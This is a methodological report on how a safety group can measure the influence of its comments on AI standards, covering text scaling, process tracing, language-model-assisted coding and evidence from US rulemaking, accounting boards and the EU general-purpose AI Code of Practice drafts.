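Text scaling estimates positions from the vocabulary of whole documents. Klüver used a program called Wordfish, which places documents along a single line according to how often each word occurs in them. Its model is:

y_ij ~ Poisson(λ_ij), with λ_ij = exp(α_i + ψ_j + β_j × ω_i)

Here y_ij is the number of times word j occurs in document i, and λ_ij is the expected number. The term α_i allows for the length of the document, and ψ_j allows for how common the word is. The weight β_j reflects how strongly the word separates one side from the other, and ω_i is the document's position, which is what the evaluator wants to find. The program estimates α_i, ψ_j, β_j and ω_i from the word counts.

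The evaluator collects submissions in one language, removes names and passages that do not concern the issue, reduces words to their stems, and runs a text-analysis program on the submissions together with the draft and the final text. The evaluator can then see which submissions the text moved towards. Vasilescu (2018) notes that researchers have used text analysis to show that EU tobacco legislation moved away from the language of public health submissions and towards the industry's.

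In *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) objected that EU position papers do not fit the method's assumptions. Klüver (2015) replied that none of their objections prevents researchers from using it successfully. Egerod tested the program against 151 hand-coded documents from three consultations on financial regulation. It worked well when the documents were long and numerous and their authors were similar. His simulations also showed that errors in a measure of influence pull estimated effects towards zero, so a study could miss a real difference between companies and civil society.

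Comments on standards rarely meet Egerod's conditions. A row on a comment form may contain fifty words, and a draft can cover a dozen issues that don't fit on a single scale. Preparing the text also removes common words, and if "should" is among them, the analysis loses the difference between a recommendation and a requirement. ECPR's *Innovative Computational Methods for Interest Group Research* (2025), a conference panel description, reports that scholars have often preferred to code by hand and suggests newer techniques that take account of context. Bunea and Ibenskas (2016), in *Estimating Interest Groups’ Policy Positions through Content Analysis*, advise choosing a technique to suit the topic, the question and the documents. For a single AI standard with about a thousand comments, that points to hand-coding, perhaps with help from a language model.

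### Process tracing and interviews

Process tracing follows one request from the commenter to the final text. The evaluator establishes what the group wanted, when it asked for it, who heard the request, how they responded, and whether the text changed afterwards. At each step, the evaluator also looks for evidence of other explanations for the change. For example, if an editor's draft dated before the comment already contained the fall-detector requirement, the comment could not have been its source.

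Interviews can fill gaps, but the people involved have reasons to exaggerate or understate what happened. Dür found that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) complained of business influence over EU trade policy, while business lobbyists complained of the power of NGOs. A survey that asks participants who was influential therefore measures reputation. Interviewing the commenter, the editor and an opponent separately helps, as does asking each for a document that supports their account.

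Because the documents are usually incomplete, process tracing tends to underestimate influence. Evaluators also disagree about how much influence a given outcome shows. Dür cites a study of an oil companies' forum that helped to block a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it influenced only technical questions. Dür disagreed because the forum had achieved its aims. The study's criterion would be useless for standards, where nearly every decision is technical.

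### Comparisons that exploit timing or outside shocks

The methods above all rely on judgement to decide whether the text would have changed without the comment. A well-chosen comparison can provide an estimate. One option is to compare clauses that drew comments with clauses in the same document that did not. The comparison has to stay within one document because some documents change a lot and also attract many comments. This happened in Fan and Yao's rules, where heavily discussed obligations changed more often overall, but the link was unclear among obligations in the same rule. More than half of the obligations with fewer than five commenters also changed, so a change after a comment is weak evidence by itself that the comment caused it.

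#### Timing

Some comments arrive too late to have much effect, such as any that DIN received on the draft of EN 18286 after the experts' London meeting. An evaluator with access to the comments could compare the share of late requests met in the final standard with the share of timely requests met. If the final text met 30% of the timely requests and 25% of the late ones, most of the changes that timely commenters got would probably have been made anyway, because late requests, which could hardly have influenced the text, were met nearly as often.

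Comparing late comments with earlier ones works only if both groups of commenters requested similar changes. The evaluator should remove late comments that repeat earlier ones and check that late commenters had not seen a revised text.

#### Outside shocks

A shock is an event outside the committee that changes who can take part for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose a grant ends and a safety expert has to leave one working group. In that group, the acceptance rate for civil society's technical comments falls from 30% to 15%. In a similar group that kept its expert, it falls from 30% to 25%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

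(15 − 30) − (25 − 30) = −10 percentage points

This estimate, known as a difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the grant had continued. That kind of assumption is often false for real events. For example, in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to have small groups of experts finish six drafts. They chose those drafts because the work on them was late, so the six probably already differed from the others.

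### Coding comments with people and language models

Most of these methods require someone to read each comment and record what the commenter asked for. Language models can do this quickly, but their accuracy depends on the question.

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models coded 1,260 comments on a US food programme. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 91–96% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 41–70% when they assigned its main argument to one of 17 expert-defined categories. All four agreed on the category for only 30% of comments. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable alternative readings, since the researchers checked the models against a single set of labels for 150 comments. An evaluator can therefore rely on a model more to identify whether a comment asks for a stricter text than to identify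 the reason it gives.

Spangher and colleagues used a model to trace comments into agencies' final rules. People checked cases in which the model had found that an agency took up a comment's wording, and confirmed 80% of them. A smaller model, which pre-selected possible matches between comments and rules, worked well for some agencies but almost failed for six others. For those six, the researchers had at most 25 true matches to check it against, and a standards committee may well provide as few.

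The instructions given to a model also affect its accuracy. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, a 2025 comparison of ways to instruct ChatGPT, accuracy in classifying summaries of legal cases rose from 50% to 77% when the researchers had it reason step by step. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from social science with many combinations of models and settings. Errors in the models' labels led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31–50% of cases. Newer models may make fewer errors, but an evaluator who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result could still easily report an effect that doesn't exist.

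Having a second model check the first is a poor substitute for human coders. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports kappa values of 0.67–0.80 between models but only 0.46–0.52 between models and people. Very high accuracy figures can also depend on agreement between models. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that the best low-cost models matched 97–99% of the reference labels, but the test included only items on which three leading models already agreed.

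*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) describes a better test, which leaves out one human coder at a time and checks whether the model's agreement with the remaining coders is higher than that coder's. The test requires several human coders, which a small safety group may not have.

A model's suggestions affect how people label text. In the study by Najera and colleagues, a human annotator changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' answers. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but human labels are an independent check only if people assign them before seeing the models' answers.

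*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful example of record keeping. Its system coded 4,322 submissions to an EU consultation by topic and had to support each topic with an exact quotation. When checked, 99.1% of the quotations matched the source. The system also recorded which passages the language model had not processed. A genuine quotation can still be assigned to the wrong topic, but a reader can quickly find the mistake by comparing the two.

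### A protocol for an AI standard

The following protocol is for a safety group that comments on one European draft and wants to know what its comments changed. Someone who did not write the comments should do at least part of the coding.

#### Before the enquiry

1. Save the draft, its published scope and any earlier version the group may keep.
2. Save the group's comments with their dates, and rank them by importance.
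3. Write down what the group wanted but decided not to request, and why.
4. Collect other participants' public position papers, and note any changes that the committee or the Commission has already announced.
5. Ask two or three people who know the committee to predict what each disputed clause will say if the group does not comment.

The third step shows when demands were softened. The predictions in the fifth step are a rough counterfactual. They may be wrong, but nobody can adjust them later to fit the outcome.

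#### Classifying commenters and comments

National bodies adopt other people's comments as their own, so the record needs separate fields for the body that submitted a comment and whoever wrote it, if known. Useful categories for authors are AI developers, companies that use AI, small firms, consultancies, civil society, public authorities and researchers. Consultants whose clients are unknown should have a separate category.

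How an evaluator classifies commenters can decide the result. Fan and Yao had to infer from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it. They attributed 28.6% of comments to organisations under a loose rule and 14.4% under a strict one. With the strict rule, they had too few cases to test one of their main findings. An evaluator should therefore repeat the analysis with the doubtful commenters in a different category.

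The unit for coding is one requested change to one clause. For each request, the coders record:

- whether it would make the text stricter, looser or neither
- whether a company would have to act differently, regardless of whether the commenter called the change editorial or technical
- who else asked for the same thing
- the committee's decision and reason
- whether the final text adopts the wording, adopts the idea in other words, goes part of the way, stays the same or moves in the opposite direction

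If several national bodies send identical comments, the coders should count one request and record how many bodies supported it.

#### How two coders check each other

The coders first practise on comments from another draft and agree on a codebook with an example for each category. They then stop changing the codebook and code separately. To avoid favouring anyone, they should not see the commenter's name or the committee's decision when they judge what a request would do. They discuss disagreements only after both have finished, and report how often they agreed before the discussion.

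They can calculate Cohen's kappa from the share of items on which they agreed (p_o) and the share on which they would have agreed by chance (p_e):

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two coders each decide that the committee adopted 10 of 100 requests, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that kappa understates agreement when most items fall into one category, and advises reading it alongside the percentage agreement. Here the low kappa reflects a real problem, because the coders agree on only 5 of the 15 requests that at least one of them considered adopted. Fan and Yao required a kappa of at least 0.70 for their hardest distinction, which is a reasonable target.

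If the group uses a language model, the coders should finish a sample of at least 100 requests before they see its answers. They should fix the prompt and the model version in advance, require a quotation for each code, and read every request on which two models disagree.

#### Which methods to combine

Dür recommends combining methods because their errors differ. Process tracing tends to miss influence, while preference attainment tends to overstate it. For one standard, the group could calculate acceptance rates for all comments, measure preference attainment on its five most important issues, and search for reused wording wherever the text changed. It could then use process tracing on the few requests that appear to have succeeded and on one or two important failures. If the standard offers a usable difference in timing, the group should add that comparison.

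Combining methods takes more time and can produce conflicting results. The table suggests what to conclude from common combinations.

| Evidence | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The text changed as requested, the committee accepted the comment, nobody else asked, and the earlier predictions were different | The comment probably had influence |
| The same, but several participants made the request | They probably had influence together |
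| The text changed as requested, but the committee's reasons are unavailable | The group succeeded, and its influence is unknown |
| The committee accepted the comment, but the final text lacks the change | The comment had no lasting effect on this edition |
| The text stayed the same although others asked to weaken it | The group may have prevented a worse text; interviews could help |

#### When comments and minutes are confidential

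The group always has its own comments, and can ask allies and opponents to share theirs. Those who agree to share may be unusually proud of their results or angry about them, so the sample will not be representative. The enquiry draft and the final standard are both on sale, and they are enough to measure preference attainment on issues where participants have published their positions.

A committee member with access to the full table of comments could code them and, with the committee's permission, publish only totals for each type of commenter. A second member should code a sample, because outsiders cannot check the work. Members should not upload confidential drafts to an outside language model without permission. They can run a model on their own computer but should test it first, as Haman found that small models that run locally still did poorly on some difficult items.

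If some outcomes remain unknown, the group should report a range. Suppose it filed 12 technical comments and can learn the committee's decision on only eight, two of which the committee accepted. Its acceptance rate is then between 17%, if the committee rejected the other four, and 50%, if it accepted them all.

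## Which kinds of comment have had influence

Most research on the influence of comments concerns US federal agencies, which publish the comments they receive on a proposed rule and explain their final decisions. Accounting standards boards leave a similar record. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models went through three public drafts before the final text.

### Business and public-interest commenters

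Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the business share of commenters rose.

Business seems to keep this advantage when the White House budget office reviews a rule. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that had been through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did.

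Public-interest groups often take little part. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines ninety Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules would protect filed only a few general comments, so the EPA had few specific requests from them to accept.

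The business advantage may be smaller on contentious rules. In *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord had research assistants score how far 256 coalitions and lone organisations got what they wanted, from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (mostly as requested). He found no relationship between business dominance of a coalition and its success. His sample over-represents rules that drew unusually many comments and is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Standards drafts rarely attract that much public attention, so a safety group will probably face conditions closer to those in the earlier research.

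### Technical and legal detail

Better-written comments may explain part of the business advantage. For the draft paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected all 264,709 comments on rules proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law. They measured a comment's success by counting the words in ten-word phrases that appeared in both the comment and the final rule document but not in the proposal.

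Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment. Wealthier banks and other companies also had more of their text reused, though the pattern was less clear for non-profits. Across 9,035 comments, each legal citation was associated with about 14 more reused words, and every ten technical terms with about one more. For listed companies, technical and legal detail accounted for much of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and lobbying expenditure did not. Non-profits with many volunteers did no better than those with few.

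Length may explain some of this, because a long comment contains more phrases that can match and usually more citations. An agency may also repeat a commenter's phrase while rejecting the request. Earlier research also disagrees about the effect of money. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Steven Rashin, one of their co-authors, which examined thousands of comments to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found no link between an organisation's resources and the changes it secured. Still, a small safety group can get expert help from a university or a sympathetic lawyer more easily than it can raise as much money as a company has.

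A comment's influence also depends on what it asks for. *When Will They Listen?* covers US rules with large economic effects, where agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests only to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy.

#### Private meetings

Companies also talk to officials in person. Libgober (2023) studied firms that lobbied over Dodd-Frank rules and looked for share price movements beyond what investors would otherwise have expected. Both comments and meetings were associated with gains worth tens of billions of dollars, but the gains were larger for meetings. When he compared each firm with its most similar competitors, only meetings were still associated with extra gains.

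Share prices reflect what investors think a rule is worth to a company, so they provide little evidence about public-interest groups. A case described by Carpenter and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the Federal Reserve wrote its rule on debit card fees, officials held several individual meetings with large banks and none with a small bank. They did not adopt the small banks' proposal for separate fee rates. The meetings may not have been the reason, but the small banks had fewer chances to answer objections.

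### Mass campaigns

In a mass campaign, an organisation writes a form letter and asks its supporters to send it. According to Judge-Lord's *Chapter 2 Public Pressure*, 100 organisations, mostly public-interest groups, mobilised more than 80% of the public comments he studied. So the number of letters depends heavily on what a few groups choose to campaign about.

Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns on EPA rules and published their full results in 2020. An earlier account by a member of the team, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), compares 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves. The researchers checked whether the changes each commenter wanted matched the changes in the final rule on five points, including who had to comply, by when, and what they had to monitor.

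| | Mass campaigns | Comments from companies and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Share the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA referred to each | 3 | 14 |
| Match between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA gave the campaigns some attention but engaged much more with the other comments. The form letters averaged only 223 words, which left little room for data or proposed wording. Campaigns by supporters of regulation also mostly demanded stricter rules, whereas regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines. Some of the gap between 26% and 42% may therefore be due to this difference in requests rather than to the form of the comments.

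Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments because the same organisation often sends both. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, for example, has lawyers who write long submissions and a digital team that collects signatures. He therefore scored whole coalitions, and counted a coalition as running a campaign if it generated at least 100 form letters.

On his five-point scale, public-interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about one point lower than those that did not, after allowing for differences such as coalition size and the agency involved. Private-interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about half a point higher than those that did not, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference.

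Judge-Lord concludes only that there is little evidence that campaigns increase success. The low score doesn't show that campaigns backfire, since a group may launch one because it already expects to lose. Agencies may also anticipate a campaign and adjust the proposal before anyone writes a letter, and this method would miss that influence.

Two of his cases help explain why the number of comments is a poor guide to influence. In one, 15 environmental organisations mobilised about 944,000 comments on a clean water rule. One of them, the Natural Resources Defense Council, also sent a 69-page technical submission. The coalition got some of what it wanted and scored 1. In the other case, three organisations supported stricter measurement of fine particles in the air. They ran no campaign and also scored 1.

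Campaigns may help indirectly, by drawing in legislators. Legislators were more likely to comment on a rule when groups mobilised public pressure, and coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, which run few of the campaigns.

Public pressure can also affect what an agency discusses. Judge-Lord's *Chapter 5 Conclusion* reports that agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice to a rule when commenters raised concerns about justice or when the rule drew many comments. This may help a group trying to get a neglected harm recognised, but an agency can discuss a harm at length without changing the requirements.

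### Coalitions

Larger coalitions tended to be more successful in Judge-Lord's sample. In his first model, doubling the number of members was associated with a rise of about 0.2 points on the five-point success scale. The link was much weaker when he left out organisations lobbying alone, so finding a few partners may matter more than turning a medium-sized coalition into a large one.

A coalition's membership seems to matter more than its size. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined jointly signed comments on nearly 350 US rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. The influence was greater for large, well-funded coalitions and for rules that attracted little public attention.

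Dwidar's *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* looked at groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. When these groups advocated for people who face several kinds of disadvantage, influence was associated with a coalition's diversity and money, but not with working in a coalition by itself. A letter signed by ten similar safety groups may therefore have less influence than one signed by a safety group, a hospital association and a company that makes the product.

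How much a coalition asks for can matter more than how many members it has. On the fine-particle rule, Judge-Lord scored a coalition of 129 industry bodies and state regulators at −1 because the EPA made a change they opposed. Six state regulators asked for much less, only more time, and scored 2 because they got it.

### Comments from groups that companies fund

Officials may trust a company's argument more when an apparently independent group agrees with it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether donations to non-profits produce such agreement. It combined comments on US rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by large companies' charitable foundations.

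In the year after receiving a donation from a company, a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as that company. Their comments were also more alike than usual, even allowing for each organisation's writing style. Donations made after the comment period had no clear link with similarity, which makes it less likely that a shared interest in the subject explains the result. An analysis of positive and negative language found no sign that non-profits were using similar words to argue against their donors.

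To find out whether agencies took notice, the researchers estimated the following relationship for each company and rule:

similarity = β × (a recently funded non-profit also commented) + company effect + rule effect + error

Here "similarity" compares the company's comment with the agency's discussion of the final rule. The company and rule effects account for companies and rules for which similarity is usually high. The estimated β was 0.16 standard deviations, or 0.11 after adjusting for writing style. Agencies that regularly cite companies by name also cited the company 33% more often when a recently funded non-profit had commented.

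Companies with an ally they had funded therefore got more attention from the agency, but this doesn't establish that they got a different rule. Bertrand and colleagues compared comments with the agency's explanation of the rule, because rules are worded too differently from comments for their method to work. They also couldn't observe every private contact with the agency, although controlling for lobbying spending did not change the result.

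The pattern could arise because non-profits change their positions to please donors, or because companies fund groups that already agree with them. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million donation from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but later described the scientific evidence as unclear. Even if a group's views are its own, an official who does not know about the donation may treat its comment and the donor's as independent evidence.

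### Comment letters to accounting boards

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body whose standards many countries require companies to follow. Like its US counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, it publishes drafts and invites comment letters before its members vote. The commenters include preparers (the companies that produce accounts), auditors, and users such as investors. This makes the IASB a closer comparison for an AI standards committee than a government agency, although its members vote as individuals rather than on behalf of countries.

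*Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Giner and Arce, 2012) analysed 539 letters about IFRS 2, the standard on paying staff with shares or share options. Some companies and consultants opposed the proposals because of their economic consequences, such as the lower profits companies would report if they recorded options as a cost. Others argued from accounting concepts, for instance that paying staff with something valuable is a cost to the company. The paper found that the board considered only the conceptual arguments and that no group had a dominant influence.

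The opponents later added conceptual arguments to their economic ones. *Conceptual changes in lease accounting* (2015), a study of a proposed standard for leases, found that companies and other interest groups had come to use conceptual and technical arguments because they thought these would be more effective. An argument that suits the board may therefore be necessary but not enough, since opponents can find one too. Board members may also have weighed the economic effects without mentioning them in their published reasons.

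*An examination of international accounting standard-setting due process* (Bamber and McMeeking, 2016) weighted comments differently and compared acceptance rates across countries and types of commenter. Later research applied the same method to IFRS 10, the standard on consolidated accounts for groups of companies. No type of commenter had much more influence than the others, but accounting firms had significantly less. Expertise evidently doesn't guarantee acceptance, although the firms may have asked for more difficult changes.

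Users of financial statements write few comment letters, but they may take part in other ways. Georgiou (2010) surveyed UK investment management firms and found that they participated more than the public record suggested.

### What the public record shows for AI standards

For AI standards, outsiders can usually see only part of the sequence from request to decision. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) asked NIST to extend its documentation draft to whole AI systems. Outsiders can see that NIST did not do so, but not what prompted the changes it did make. For EN 18286, they cannot match the comments with the committee's decisions, and neither record measures how much influence comments had.

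The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a more useful case because anyone can compare its drafts. The independent experts who chaired its four working groups wrote the text, and commenters had no vote. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its stricter section applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, meaning those with the most advanced capabilities and the potential for large-scale harm.

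After the first draft, the chairs received 354 written submissions, according to BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback*. Commenters had less than four weeks, including the Christmas holidays, to respond to the second draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* also announced working group meetings and separate workshops for model providers and for representatives of member states. Civil society could therefore speak at the working group meetings, while providers also had their own forum.

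#### How the drafts changed

Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the dates of the three drafts. The table tracks two subjects across the drafts.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Performance indicators |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks | None |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | On the main list, if illegal | Preliminary indicators added |
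| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | On the optional list | Removed |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Not among the risks every provider must assess | Not restored |

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the main list no longer included automated AI research or discrimination, and manipulation had become harmful manipulation. The final Code kept the remaining four risks, but it also requires providers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

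CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the third draft treated discrimination and harm to privacy as optional, even though the Act's introductory text gives them as examples of risk. CDT attributed this to a narrow interpretation of the Act that counts only risks resulting from a model's most advanced capabilities. A model can be biased without being especially capable, so discrimination fits that interpretation poorly.

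The performance indicators would have given outsiders something to measure. BABL AI presented them as one of the second draft's improvements, but the third draft dropped them less than three months later. LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft as focusing more on results than on prescriptive rules and giving providers flexibility in how they achieved the Code's safety aims. Anyone who had asked for indicators could have seen the request met in one draft and reversed in the next.

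The provisions on outside evaluation are harder to interpret because they include a general requirement that safety groups can point to as a gain and exemptions that companies can point to. The third draft called for independent assessment before release unless a model was sufficiently safe. The final Code also calls for independent evaluators, but it exempts a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and a provider that cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early enough.

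#### What the sequence can and cannot show

The final Code has no performance indicators and treats discrimination as less central than the first draft did. CDT did not get discrimination back on the main list. The drafts cannot show whether companies caused either change.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes substantial changes to feedback from the survey, provider workshops and working groups, but it does not identify which commenters prompted which changes. Companies may have asked for fewer indicators, or the chairs may have decided that nobody could measure them reliably. The chairs may also have acted on a legal interpretation they already held, which is how CDT explains the risk list.

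An unchanged passage can also be misleading. The chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they might not have addressed some elements yet. A commenter whose request had no effect on that draft could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet addressed it.

Some of the text outside the performance indicators became stricter. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter moved from general principles to specific operational standards and added a duty to keep information up to date.

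To measure influence, a researcher would need the individual submissions, notes of the provider workshops and the chairs' working drafts.

### How far the findings apply to standards committees

Agency staff decide what to do with other people's comments, whereas people who comment in JTC 21 may also draft the standard, challenge the editor's decisions and help to settle their country's vote. Written comments therefore account for less of a participant's influence in JTC 21. Working group meetings probably offer an advantage similar to that of the private meetings in Libgober's research, because an expert can answer an objection before the editor rejects a comment. A safety group that submits a strong letter but has no expert in the working group may have less influence than the US findings on technical detail suggest.

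US agencies also have a legal reason to take detailed comments seriously, since a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important argument. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes very long submissions from organised interests that seem designed partly to build a record for later lawsuits. A standards committee has to decide on every comment, but a commenter can't normally ask a court to review its reasons.

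The Commission's review of European harmonised standards partly takes the place of the courts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, so a committee has good reason to listen to a comment showing that a clause falls short of the AI Act. SC 42's international standards face no such review, so legal arguments will probably count for less there, and a test that works in several countries may be more persuasive.

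The accounting research applies most directly to the choice of argument. The IASB preferred reasons that fitted its own concepts, and the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act on similar grounds. But the IASB's resistance to dominance by one group may not extend to AI standards, because IASB members vote as individuals, whereas a company can take part in several national bodies and help decide each one's vote.

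Form letters are likely to matter even less in a standards committee than at an agency. If 5,000 people send the same comment to a national standards body, its committee may combine them into one row on the comment form or decide not to forward the comment. The same comment from five national bodies matters more because each body has a vote.

Hidden funding could do at least as much damage in a committee as at an agency, because members look for signs of broad agreement and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. A safety group that receives money from an AI developer should disclose it in its comments, even if the developer had no say in them. Opponents could use an omission to discredit a sound proposal.

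### One letter, a coalition or a campaign

If a group wants to change a particular clause, the evidence favours a detailed comment with exact wording, a reason the committee already accepts as relevant, and any data the group has. The comment should come first even if the group later wants partners or public support, because partners and supporters will need something specific to endorse. It also takes fewer resources than seeking either, and the group can resubmit it at the next revision.

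A coalition is worth the extra work when a proposed change would cost someone money or has a serious opponent. For example, a safety group that wants a standard on fall detectors to require separate results for slow falls could ask a hospital association in one country, a consumer group in another and a small manufacturer in a third to take the same text to their national standards bodies. The manufacturer may be the most useful partner, because it can testify that the test is affordable. Each partner should add its own evidence, since a committee may treat identical letters as one opinion.

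Negotiating a joint text takes time, and partners may ask the group to weaken it. If the hospital association will support only a recommendation, the group can submit the stricter requirement alone and let the association describe the injuries it has seen. The committee would then have independent evidence of the same problem, and the group would keep its main request.

A public campaign is better suited to decisions that politicians make than to the wording of a test, where it makes little sense. Those decisions include whether the Commission should request a standard for general-purpose models and whether a government should object to a cited one. The US research gives some support for this use of campaigns, since coalitions did better when more legislators supported them. The group should still have a detailed proposal ready, because a minister who agrees to act will need to know which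 clause to change.
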